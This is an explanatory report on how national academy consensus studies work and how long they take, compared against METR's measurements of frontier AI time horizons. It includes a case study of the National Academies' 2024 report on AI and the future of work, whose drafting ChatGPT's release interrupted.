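# Academy studies and the pace of frontier AI: timelines, faster formats and policy relevance

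## What academies produce and how fast frontier AI changes

A national academy of sciences is an honorary society of leading researchers that also advises its country's government. Existing members elect new ones on the strength of their research. When a ministry or legislature wants experts outside government to answer a technical question, the academy assembles a group, many of them not members, and publishes their conclusions. The US Congress created the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private body to advise the nation on science and technology. Academies for engineering (founded in 1964) and medicine (1970) operate under the same charter. The three work together as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the National Academies).

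Academies' most formal product is the consensus study, a report in which an appointed committee agrees on findings and usually on recommendations. These studies commonly take 18 to 24 months. That is tolerable for subjects such as bridge maintenance or infant nutrition, but the most capable AI models change a good deal in that time, so a report about them can describe systems that have already been replaced when it is published. How much harm this does depends on the kind of document and on how fast AI is changing.

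### Where an academy's authority comes from

Governments employ many scientists, but they go to an academy for an answer that opponents will find harder to dismiss as what the agency wanted to hear. Sometimes the legislature orders the study. Congress asked for one on AI and jobs in section 5105 of the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. The opening pages of the resulting National Academies report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), show most of what gives such a report its authority.

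Ten people wrote it, only four of whom were elected members of one of the academies. Elected members give the institution its standing, but each study needs people who know the subject. About 6,000 experts, both members and non-members, volunteer for the National Academies each year. In AI, this can create conflicts of interest, since many of the people who know the systems best work for companies that build or use them. The committee on AI and jobs included employees of Microsoft, J.P. Morgan and the payroll company ADP, and its report discloses an unavoidable conflict of interest.

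The draft then goes through report review. Outside experts, who are anonymous to the committee during the review, judge whether the text answers the statement of task (the written question that the committee must answer) without going beyond it, and whether the evidence supports each claim. A volunteer monitor decides whether the committee has dealt adequately with their comments. The institution must approve the report before the public or the sponsor, who pays for the study, receives it. The nine reviewers of the report on AI and jobs included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting the industry's claims. Reviewers do not endorse the conclusions or see the final draft before release.

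Federal law partly protects the independence of consensus studies from their sponsors. Under section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a federal agency may not use an academy committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. Under their own rules, the National Academies turn down work that looks like advocacy or has a foregone conclusion, and they avoid projects that would require value judgments. They also decline questions that lack enough evidence, which could exclude some of the questions governments most want to ask about new AI models.

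The National Academy of Sciences attributes the credibility of its reports to its reputation for independent, objective and nonpartisan advice. This self-description explains why an official might trust a report, but it is not evidence that the reports turn out to be right.

The National Academies do not revise published reports when the science changes, a rule that bears directly on AI. They make only minor factual corrections soon after release. They may change a draft in progress to reflect a rapidly evolving technology, or take up the topic again in a new study. A committee can therefore account for new developments in a report only before sign-off, though the report remains on the public website and can still be cited after it is out of date.

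### Four kinds of document

Some academy publications carry more authority than others. The National Academies briefly define their document types in the front matter of their reports.

A consensus study report presents the evidence-based consensus a committee has reached on its statement of task. The report has passed independent peer review and represents the position of the National Academies as an institution. The committee exists only for that task. According to the National Academies' *Consensus Studies* page, its purpose is to give formal advice, and it must be "appropriately knowledgeable and balanced."

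A rapid expert consultation is a shorter document by subject-matter experts on a narrow topic "that can be supported by a body of evidence". It presents its authors' own views and contains no policy recommendations. The institution reviews it before release. The National Academies published one in 2026 on what recent advances in AI mean for cybersecurity.

Workshop proceedings record the presentations and discussions at an event. The National Academies' *Workshops* page describes a workshop as a structured, public-facing event at which a range of participants explore a topic of mutual interest. Participants do not have to agree, and the opinions in the proceedings are those of the people who voiced them. The other participants, the planning committee and the National Academies do not endorse them.

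A position paper is a short statement or commentary, from an academy or from authors it convened, that argues a view without a full study behind it. The front matter has no entry for this looser category. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, mentions a paper that fits this description. In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences convened a group of experts on the responsible use of AI in research, and their paper appeared in the academy's journal, *PNAS*.

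| Product | Who speaks | Does it recommend? | Is it reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus study | The committee, and through it the institution | Usually | Yes, by independent outside experts |
| Rapid expert consultation | The named authors | No policy recommendations | Yes, by the institution before release |
| Workshop proceedings | Each participant, for himself or herself | No; individual speakers may | As a record of what participants said |
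| Position paper | The authors, or the academy if it issues the paper | Often | Depends on the academy or journal |

The column on who speaks is the most important one for someone who has to use the advice. An official who writes that "the National Academies recommend" a policy needs to cite a consensus study. A striking line from a workshop may be the view of one vendor's representative. A rapid expert consultation can summarize what the evidence indicates about a danger, but the ministry will have to decide what to do about it.

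### How fast frontier AI changes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change every year, and lately every season. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a frontier model in early 2025, but by the end of 2026 it was several generations behind.

This movement is hard to measure because models soon score near the maximum on any fixed test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about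 an hour, and speeding up a financial program with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried the tasks.

For each model the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time *t*. In simplified form it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

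where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the fraction is one half, as the definition requires. Plotting *h* against each model's release date gives the trend.

In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon at the frontier had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is a 32-fold increase, or about one doubling every four months. The older trend would have produced a horizon of about six hours. The task sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but the increase is much closer to the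 new rate than to the old one.

Over *m* months, with a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*). For the usual length of a consensus study this gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in 18 months | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 5 | 32 times | 6.7 | about 100 times |
| 7 months (March 2025 estimate) | 2.6 | about 6 times | 3.4 | about 11 times |

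Suppose a sponsor and an academy agree on a statement of task when the best models can manage one-hour tasks, and the committee publishes its report 18 months later. At the older rate, the best models would by then manage six-hour tasks, and the question would probably still make sense as written. At the current rate, they would manage 32-hour tasks, most of a working week, and after two years they would manage 100-hour tasks. By then, a question about AI assisting programmers may have become a question about AI replacing some of them.

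Forecasts have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their seven-month doubling trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 167 hours in under ten months, in the second half of 2027. The measurements also became less reliable. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. That was 14 months after the first paper, less time than most consensus studies take.

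### How far to trust the measure

The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than the horizon of any single model. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the resulting uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier, had an estimated horizon of about five hours.

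*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's calculations to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Plausible systematic errors changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the available data could not be used to test for one possible bias, that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. An error of 10% in the 3.6-month figure would put growth over 18 months between 23 and 47 times, a range that makes little difference to planning a study.

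*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, so a horizon 32 times as long does not mean a system is 32 times as capable. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth therefore required little improvement in capability. Today's horizons are well above that range, which makes the recent doublings harder to dismiss.

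The larger doubt is about coverage, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also self-contained, and a program can score them. METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The human times also come from people new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues looked at real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A horizon of eight hours is therefore closer to a day's work by a new freelancer than to a day's work by an experienced employee. The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was about a fifth of the headline figure, though it grew at a similar pace.

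AI has progressed more slowly on work that calls for judgment. METR's November 2026 update included some work of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a story in MIT Technology Review, reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the benchmark misleads about real work. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own internal use and 41 times as long as those Google observed. If that gap of about five doublings stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by some 18 months and follow the same path. Naam thinks the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's figures from June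 to October 2026. Four months at one company is weak evidence of a trend, but the gap is large enough that a horizon is not a reliable description of what AI does in an ordinary office.

Whether a longer horizon makes a policy finding wrong depends on what the finding is based on. Suppose a committee finds that a labor ministry has no reliable data on which firms use AI and for what. A 32-fold increase in the horizon would not make that finding false, and would probably make it more urgent. If the same committee advises that junior programmers' jobs are safe because no model can finish a day's programming unaided, the advice loses its basis as soon as one can. Many findings are harder to classify because they concern what people do with the technology. A hospital may take years to adopt a system that already works because of cost, liability or habit, and a report that describes those obstacles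 can stay accurate through several generations of models.

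## The steps of a consensus study and where the months go

A consensus study begins with a request and ends with a public report. Much of the time in between goes to raising money, assembling a committee of unpaid experts and reviewing their draft. Which steps take longest matters for AI because the sponsor sets the question near the beginning and the committee publishes its answer at the end.

The National Academies described the steps of a consensus study in a guide for new committee members, revised in 2005. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reprinted the guide in *NRC Report Development Procedures*. The NRC, or National Research Council, was then the institution's operating arm. The guide is old, but the National Academies described the first stage in almost the same words on their website in 2016, and their current review rules follow the same pattern.

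### Request, statement of task and contract

Requests for studies come from Congress, federal agencies and foundations. Volunteers on the institution's boards also develop ideas and then look for funding. Congress writes its requests into a bill or the report that accompanies one, so the first delay is the time the bill takes to pass.

Staff and board members then work out the study's statement of task, length and cost with the sponsor. The executive committee of the Governing Board must approve the task, work plan and budget. Its criteria include whether the question is important and timely and whether the institution is competent to answer it. The committee often changes the task or the plan, and occasionally turns a study down. This step protects against badly framed questions. The guide gives no usual length for it, but a sponsor who arrives with a clear question can presumably shorten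 it.

The question is hard to change later. Under the guide, a committee that found its task inadequate had to petition the executive committee, since a group balanced for one question may be the wrong group for another. The National Academies' current rules also require every sponsor to agree to a substantive change. A sponsor who wants advice on AI therefore has a reason not to name particular models or products in the statement of task. If it does, the committee may have to either petition for a change or answer an outdated question.

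Funding comes next, and it involves the longest documented wait. The National Academies receive no direct appropriation and advise the government under contract, as Graves (2018) notes in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress*. Even a study ordered by law has to wait while an agency negotiates the contract. Peter Blair, who then ran the National Academies' division for engineering and physical sciences, told the House of Representatives in 2006 that procurement often takes six to nine months after Congress mandates a study. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service review, quotes his testimony. The wait does not include competitive bidding, because the National Academies do not compete for federal contracts.

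During those months no committee is working on the question. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best AI models grows three- to sixfold before the study starts. The procurement rules protect public money but don't make the report more accurate, so saving time here would do the least harm. Blair suggested a unit within the National Academies that would have base funding and take on studies through something like task orders. The parties would agree on general terms once, and each new study would need only a short order.

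The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, already has a narrower arrangement of this sort. Since 2002 it has had a standing contract with the National Academies, which it uses to find outside experts for its own assessments of new technologies. The National Academy of Public Administration, a separate body that advises on how government works, described the contract in a 2019 review published by the House Science Committee.

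Sponsors can also cause delay by changing their priorities, because so much of the money comes from the federal government. *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, describes the National Academies as "greatly dependent on federal funds" for their studies, workshops and reports. An academy with its own money can skip negotiating with sponsors. The 2005 guide mentions endowments that the National Academies were building for this purpose. They paid for their 2025 climate study themselves and finished it in weeks.

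Figures for a study's cost are less reliable than those for its length. PolicyRisk's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine* (2026), an online reference page, gives a typical range of $800,000 to $2 million. It cites no source and wrongly implies that academy committees never have to hold open meetings, so the range is at best a rough guide. Committee members receive only their expenses. Blair acknowledged that many people thought the studies were expensive, and attributed part of the cost to negotiating a separate contract for each one. At the same 2006 hearing of the House Science Committee, Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said the process could be "slow and expensive".

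### Choosing and balancing the committee

Staff ask a wide range of people to suggest committee members. The sponsor may suggest candidates but does not choose them. Several levels of the institution review the proposed slate, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional committee, usually of 10 to 20 people. The institution posts their names and short biographies online for public comment. Each candidate also fills in a confidential form about professional, consulting and financial connections and positions taken in public.

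The guide distinguishes a point of view from a conflict of interest. An economist who has argued for years that AI will raise wages has a point of view, and the institution can balance it by appointing someone who disagrees. An economist who owns a large stake in an AI company has a conflict of interest, because the committee's findings could affect the value of the shares. That person has to leave unless the institution decides the conflict is unavoidable and discloses it. If a committee looks lopsided, the institution usually adds members. This makes the report harder to dismiss as partisan, but meetings become harder to schedule and more people have to agree.

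Several of these checks already run alongside the committee's work. The provisional committee holds its first meeting before it is formally approved, and members discuss their backgrounds and conflicts there in closed session. Staff then investigate any problems, and formal approval follows. The search for members is harder to overlap with the committee's work, because the committee doesn't exist until the search is finished. In 2026 the National Academies listed a study for the Department of War as "In Formation". The study covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and its effect on materials research.

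### The legal minimum in Section 15

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to regulate the outside committees that advise federal agencies. The U.S. Congress's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* amendments (1997) removed academy committees from the act's definition of an advisory committee, retroactive to October 1972, and added Section 15, which sets conditions for academy advice. The section's current wording is in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Public Administration*.

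Section 15 restricts the agency that receives the advice. Besides barring government control of the committee, it lets the agency use the advice only if the academy has met these requirements:

- The academy must publish the names and brief biographies of members and give the public a reasonable opportunity to comment on them.
- Members must tell the academy about relevant conflicts of interest. The academy must make its best efforts to exclude people who have them, unless it finds a conflict unavoidable and promptly discloses it.
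- The academy must also make its best efforts to balance the committee fairly and to ensure that the final report reflects its own independent judgment.
- Meetings at which the committee gathers information from outsiders must be open, and the academy must publish brief summaries of its other meetings.
- The academy must publish the final report and, afterwards, the names of the principal reviewers.

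None of these requirements specifies a number of days. The public can comment on members after their appointment if earlier comment is impracticable. The section sets no minimum number of meetings and does not require the members to agree. It does not explicitly require outside review, but it does require the reviewers to be named, which implies that some review has taken place. Most of the detail comes from the National Academies' own procedures.

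| Step | Section 15 | The National Academies' 2005 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on members | A reasonable opportunity, before appointment or just after | The provisional list goes online, and members discuss balance at the first meeting |
| Notice of open meetings | Public notice | Preferably 14 days before the meeting |
| Summary of a closed meeting | As soon as practicable | Within 10 days |
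| Outside review of the draft | Names of principal reviewers after publication | Compulsory for every report |
| Telling the sponsor the results | No rule on timing | No more than 24 hours before public release |

A committee can read and draft during a 14-day notice period, and staff can write the summary of one meeting while they prepare the next. The legal requirements therefore account for very little of the time an 18-month study takes. An academy that wants to work faster has to change its own practices or find members who can give it more time.

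By its wording, Section 15 applies only to advice from committees that an academy creates under an agreement with a federal agency. Studies that an academy does for a foundation or pays for itself appear to fall outside it, but the National Academies apply the same procedures to consensus studies in general. The law also lets an academy close a data-gathering meeting to protect the kinds of information that agencies may withhold from the public. The guide's examples include classified and proprietary information. A committee could therefore hear an AI company's unpublished test results in private if the institution's leaders agreed in advance.

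### Briefings, deliberation and drafting

Once the committee starts work, its members hear invited speakers in open sessions and read the published research. The National Academies have no laboratories, so a committee depends mainly on other people's tests to learn what a new model can do. The open sessions let critics of the sponsor hear the evidence presented to the committee and submit their own.

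Members do this work in addition to their jobs. Blair said that studies take so long partly because busy people's schedules are hard to coordinate. Fewer meetings, shorter meetings or video calls would help, but under the guide a conference call with an outsider still counts as a data-gathering meeting and has to be open.

A National Academy of Medicine study of the nursing profession shows how the number of meetings can grow. Its committee held open meetings in Chicago, Philadelphia and Seattle, then added another when COVID-19 arrived, according to Susan Hassmiller's *The National Academy of Medicine is About to Release a New Future of Nursing Report* (Campaign for Action, 2021). Hassmiller, who worked on the study at the academy and also advised the foundation that sponsored it, wrote that consensus studies generally take "a few years". The extra meeting is evidence that a committee can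 respond to a large change mid-study if its members have the time.

In the nursing study, the sponsoring foundation also supported outside researchers, who worked in parallel with the committee and produced a historical analysis and workforce studies for it to consider. This saves time because the committee does not have to wait for its own meetings to generate new evidence. It also gives the sponsor a second way to influence the study, besides the statement of task. The public file of everything outsiders give the committee offers some protection, since readers can check what the sponsor's researchers contributed.

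After the open sessions, the committee deliberates in private, which protects members from pressure while they change their minds. Most committees eventually issue a unanimous report, but a member who disagrees may publish a dissent. The guide advises members to seek consensus without weakening their conclusions much to get it, and notes that explaining a disagreement can be more useful than agreeing on very little. That advice could also save time in a field as unsettled as AI, because a committee that cannot agree on how soon AI will automate a certain kind of work can set out the competing views and move on.

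Individual members often draft separate chapters, though the whole committee is the author of the report. Drafting can overlap with the meetings. The National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) describes how staff combined presentations, discussions and members' text into preliminary drafts, which members went over at their third and fourth meetings and many times in between. Drafting early saves time at the end, but the evidence in the draft may be out of date by then. A chapter on AI capabilities finished after the second meeting has to be checked again before the committee signs off.

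### Review, editing and release

The draft then goes to outside reviewers. The committee must answer their comments in writing but does not have to accept them. According to the review guidelines that the EPA reprinted, the most common fault in drafts is failing to document the conclusions and recommendations adequately. A committee that records its evidence as it goes will have less to fix at this stage.

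The report on AI and jobs had nine reviewers, but Hassmiller wrote that there can be up to a few dozen. Some subjects need additional review inside the institution, including legal questions and recommendations about an agency's budget, organization or statutory powers. Under the older guidelines, committees were supposed to avoid recommending reorganizations or larger budgets unless the sponsor had specifically asked for it. A ministry that wants to know whether it needs a new AI agency should therefore put the question in the statement of task.

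Review is hard to run alongside drafting because reviewers have to judge whether the whole report answers its question. Review must be finished before the report is released. Neither the guide nor the current rules give a usual length for review. An academy can shorten it by recruiting reviewers before the draft is ready and giving them a firm deadline. Using fewer reviewers would be faster still, but it would remove some of the protection that distinguishes a consensus study from a group of experts writing under their own names.

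Once the committee and the institution have signed off, staff edit the report and plan its release. The National Academies Press also issues reports as prepublication copies, so some of the production work can wait. The sponsor is briefed no more than 24 hours before the public and cannot ask for changes. The guide gives two reasons for the secrecy: conclusions can change until the final sign-off, and critics could accuse a sponsor briefed early of having approved the findings. This protection delays the sponsor's use of the findings. An agency writing an AI rule, for example, cannot act on a conclusion the committee reached six months earlier, because the agency does not know about it.

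### Where the 18-to-24-month figure comes from

The National Academies' own figures differ slightly from the familiar range of 18 to 24 months. The 2005 guide gives the usual length of a study as six months to two years, and its diagram starts the project when the funding arrives. In 2006 Blair gave an average of 18 months and added that some studies took longer. He attributed the length to the study process, the members' schedules, and the time needed for peer review, editing, production and release. He separately counted the six to nine months of procurement needed before a study can begin. Adding that to his average gives 24 to 27 months from the time Congress mandates a study.

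The phrase "eighteen to twenty-four months" appears in the 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, but there it refers to technology assessments, the long reports on a technology's effects that Congress orders from the GAO. A table in the same review gives 12 to 24 months for these assessments. PolicyRisk gives 18 to 24 months for a typical academy study in one passage and 12 to 18 months "from commissioning to release" in another, without explaining the difference.

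Some of the variation may come from when people start counting. Suppose the president signs a law ordering a study in January 2027. The agency and the academy complete the contract in August, the committee first meets in November, and the report appears in February 2029. The seven months of procurement and the 18 months from contract to release follow Blair's figures, but the three months for choosing the committee are an assumption.

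| Start of the count | Months to release | Growth in the AI time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Law (January 2027) | 25 | about 120 times |
| Contract (August 2027) | 18 | 32 times |
| First meeting (November 2027) | 15 | about 18 times |

By a committee member's count this is a 15-month study, but a congressional aide would count more than two years. The aide's count is the useful one for planning because it starts when someone first needed the answer. Since each Congress lasts two years, Blair's figures imply that a study will always arrive in a later Congress than the one that ordered it, when the members who asked for it may have left. His average is now 20 years old, and individual studies can differ from it widely. The study of AI and work, for example, took much longer.

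### How much a faster contract would save

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995, did not need a new contract for every study. It had its own staff and an annual budget of about $20 million in its later years. Its reports still generally took 18 months or longer, according to the Congressional Research Service. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University attributed this to the breadth of the studies and the rigor of the peer review. Guaranteed funding would probably save an academy most of the six to nine months of procurement, but the OTA's record gives little reason to expect that it would shorten the 18 months that follow.

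Lawmakers disagreed about how much the delay mattered. At the 2006 hearing, Representative Dana Rohrabacher complained that the OTA's reports were always late and often arrived after the debate was over. Representative Rush Holt replied that its work on subjects such as software copyright and electronic surveillance was still useful more than a decade later. Both could be right, since a report that arrives too late for a vote may still help with a problem that Congress has not solved.

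The British Parliament gets shorter reports much faster from its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which publishes briefings called POSTnotes. The 2019 review for Congress describes them as four to six pages long, based on as many as 20 to 30 interviews, and ready in less than three months. Parliament's own staff write them, so no committee of volunteers has to schedule meetings or agree on recommendations. At the current rate, the time horizon of the best AI models would not quite double while one was being prepared.

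## A worked example: the study of AI and work that ChatGPT interrupted

The National Academies released *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* nearly 47 months after Congress ordered it. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost exactly halfway through that period. By then the committee had heard nine of its eleven outside speakers but had not yet met to discuss ideas for the final report. The committee's calendar and the report's text show how it dealt with a change in the technology partway through the study.

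### The calendar

Almost the same request had appeared before the law passed, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), a bill introduced that March. Lawmakers therefore wrote the question before OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. It still made sense four years later because it was broad, covering the "current and future impact" of AI on the workforce without naming any product.

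The request became section 5105 of the U.S. Congress' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*. Congress gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to sign a contract and required the report within two years of enactment. Because the two years began at enactment, time spent on the contract reduced the time left for the study. In the same act, Congress gave the National Academies 270 days to review possible interference with military GPS devices, but counted those days from the signing of the agreement.

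The National Academies' online calendar lists the second to tenth meetings and the release. Combined with the statutory deadlines and OpenAI's release dates, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event | Months after the law |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2021 | The law takes effect | 0 |
| April 1, 2021 | Deadline for the contract | 3 |
| July 6, 2022 | First outside briefings (second meeting) | 18 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 23 |
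| December 7, 2022 | Last outside briefings (fifth meeting) | 23 |
| January 1, 2023 | Deadline for the report | 24 |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 26 |
| March 17, 2023 | The only in-person meeting (sixth) | 26 |
| October 13, 2023 | Last listed meeting (tenth) | 33 |
| November 21, 2024 | Release | 47 |

The study took about 18 months to reach its first outside briefing, 15 more to reach its last meeting and another 13 to reach the public. It missed the deadline by almost 23 months. METR measured a seven-month doubling time for the time horizon of the best models in those years, which implies growth of about 100 times over the whole period.

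### What caused the delay

ChatGPT did not cause the missed deadline. When OpenAI released it, the report was due in a month and the committee was still hearing from speakers. The meeting to discuss ideas for the final report took place in March 2023, after the deadline had passed.

The first 18 months covered the contract, the statement of task, the choice of ten members and a first meeting, which the calendar lists without a date. The National Academies' project page does not give a date for the contract either, so it is unclear whether the foundation met its 90-day limit. If procurement took the six to nine months that Peter Blair described to Congress in 2006, another nine to twelve months remain unexplained. Procurement may have been faster, because the money probably came through an existing award. The National Academies give the grant number as CNS-1937181, and the foundation's award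 numbers normally begin with the fiscal year of the proposal, which would be 2019, before the law existed.

The committee met nine times over the next 15 months, for a total of about 23 scheduled hours. The one in-person meeting took seven of those hours, and most of the others lasted two hours or less. This fits Blair's explanation that members' busy schedules slow studies down. It is weaker evidence of how much work the members did, since the calendar does not record drafting and reading between meetings. A committee that could set aside three full days would have had the same amount of meeting time, but less time to think between meetings.

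The last 13 months are the hardest to explain. The committee held no more listed meetings, and the remaining work was presumably to finish the draft, respond to reviewers, edit and publish. The public record doesn't show when the draft went out for review or came back. The study's program officer is listed only through December 31, 2023, which left a board director and an administrative coordinator as its named staff. A departure at that stage could slow a project, but nothing in the record shows that it did.

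The footnotes show that editing continued for at least nine months after the last meeting. The National Academies' introduction cites a news article from November 6, 2023, and a chart in the productivity chapter uses data retrieved on August 1, 2024. This final stretch probably harmed the text more than the slow start did. The committee had written little by its first briefings, so the early delay mostly postponed the answer. During the last 13 months, the answer existed but was aging, while the time horizon of the best models nearly quadrupled.

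### Briefings before and after ChatGPT

Eleven people briefed the committee, according to the National Academies' list of presentations. Nine spoke between July and September 2022, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, Andrew Ng of the online education company Coursera, James Manyika of Google and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, spoke on December 7, one week after ChatGPT appeared. The list contains no briefings after GPT-4 was released.

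Several of the early speakers knew language models well, but they could not have described how the public would take to ChatGPT or how a customer service department would use it. The committee wrote that it had drawn on the presentations to form its main assumptions about AI and work, the first of which is that AI had reached an inflection point, driven largely by the models behind ChatGPT. Most of the evidence for that assumption must have come from elsewhere.

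According to the National Academies' chapter on AI, parts of its survey of technical progress are based on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. Both of the chapter's illustrations of what GPT-4 could do come from that paper. Eric Horvitz, a member of the committee, worked at Microsoft and co-wrote the paper. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor. Having Horvitz on the committee probably helped it catch up with GPT-4 quickly, since few people outside the two companies had studied the model for as long. But the report's account of GPT-4 therefore relied heavily on a company with a financial interest in the model. The committee could have checked that account by holding one or two more open briefings in the spring of 2023 with outside researchers who had tested GPT-4, which would have taken a few hours.

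The report's review brought in some more skeptical views, such as Arvind Narayanan's. But three of the nine reviewers (Clark, Oswald and Nikolas Zolas of the Census Bureau) had already briefed the committee, as had Acemoglu, who helped oversee the review. Their knowledge of the subject and the study was useful, but they were less likely than newcomers to notice what the committee had not heard.

### A text written at several different times

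The committee and its editors updated the report unevenly, so passages from different years appear side by side. These examples come from the chapters on AI, productivity and the workforce:

| Passage in the report | When it was current | Situation at release in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The U.S. unemployment rate is back at 3.5% | Spring 2023 | The latest rate was 4.1% |
| GPT-4 is among the most capable language models | July 2023 | OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1-preview |
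| California has let Cruise run robotaxis around the clock in San Francisco | August 2023 | The state had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 |
| OpenAI's marketplace for ChatGPT plugins has hundreds of applications | 2023 | OpenAI had closed it in spring 2024 |
| Google is developing a model called Gemini | Before December 2023 | Google had released Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 |

The chapter containing the plugin example also includes economic data from 2024. Someone updated the productivity charts but left in a description of a product that no longer existed. Economic series are easy to update because a statistical agency publishes the next figure in the same format, whereas someone who knows what has changed in AI has to reread and rewrite a paragraph about it.

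The report is inconsistent about Gemini's status. One passage in the AI chapter describes it as a model that Google "is developing", while another lists it with GPT-4 among the major models whose algorithms are trade secrets. The National Academies' concluding chapter describes both models as released "just over the past year". That was accurate for a few months from December 2023, when Google released Gemini and GPT-4 was nine months old, but GPT-4 was 20 months old by the time the report was published.

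Several important models came out between the last meeting and publication:

- In late 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and Google released Gemini 1.0.
- In the first half of 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5, Anthropic released Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation.
- In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was close to the best closed models and free to download.
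- In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering.
- In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing.

The last two matter most for a report about work. The committee's second finding cites failures of reasoning as one example of AI's imperfections, and o1-preview was the first major product built specifically to reduce such failures. A model that can use ordinary office software can attempt tasks that a model in a chat window cannot. Neither release proved the committee wrong, since both systems still made many mistakes. But a reader in November 2024 would have found nothing in the report's AI chapter about the two developments most likely to change which tasks AI could do next.

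### What the committee did well

The report would have been worse if the committee had met its deadline of January 1, 2023. It would have had one month to take account of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 would have appeared ten weeks after publication. Instead, about 17 of the 23 scheduled meeting hours came after ChatGPT's release, as did all the meetings listed for work on the final report. The committee kept its original name, "Automation and the U.S. Workforce: An Update", but described the result as a reconceptualization. But the delay helped by luck. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2023, the same schedule would have produced a report that overlooked it or added it at the last minute.

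Much of the argument also does not depend on any particular model, and applies to a 2026 model as well as it did to GPT-4. In the National Academies' workforce chapter, the committee argues that how AI changes the value of workers' expertise matters more to them than whether it reduces the total number of jobs. It compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but in 2021 the controllers' median pay was $131,000 and the guards' was $31,500, because few people can do the controllers' job. Technology can raise the value of scarce knowledge, as radar does for controllers, or lower it. When Uber brought satellite navigation and new competition to London, there were still as many taxi drivers, but their earnings fell by about 10%.

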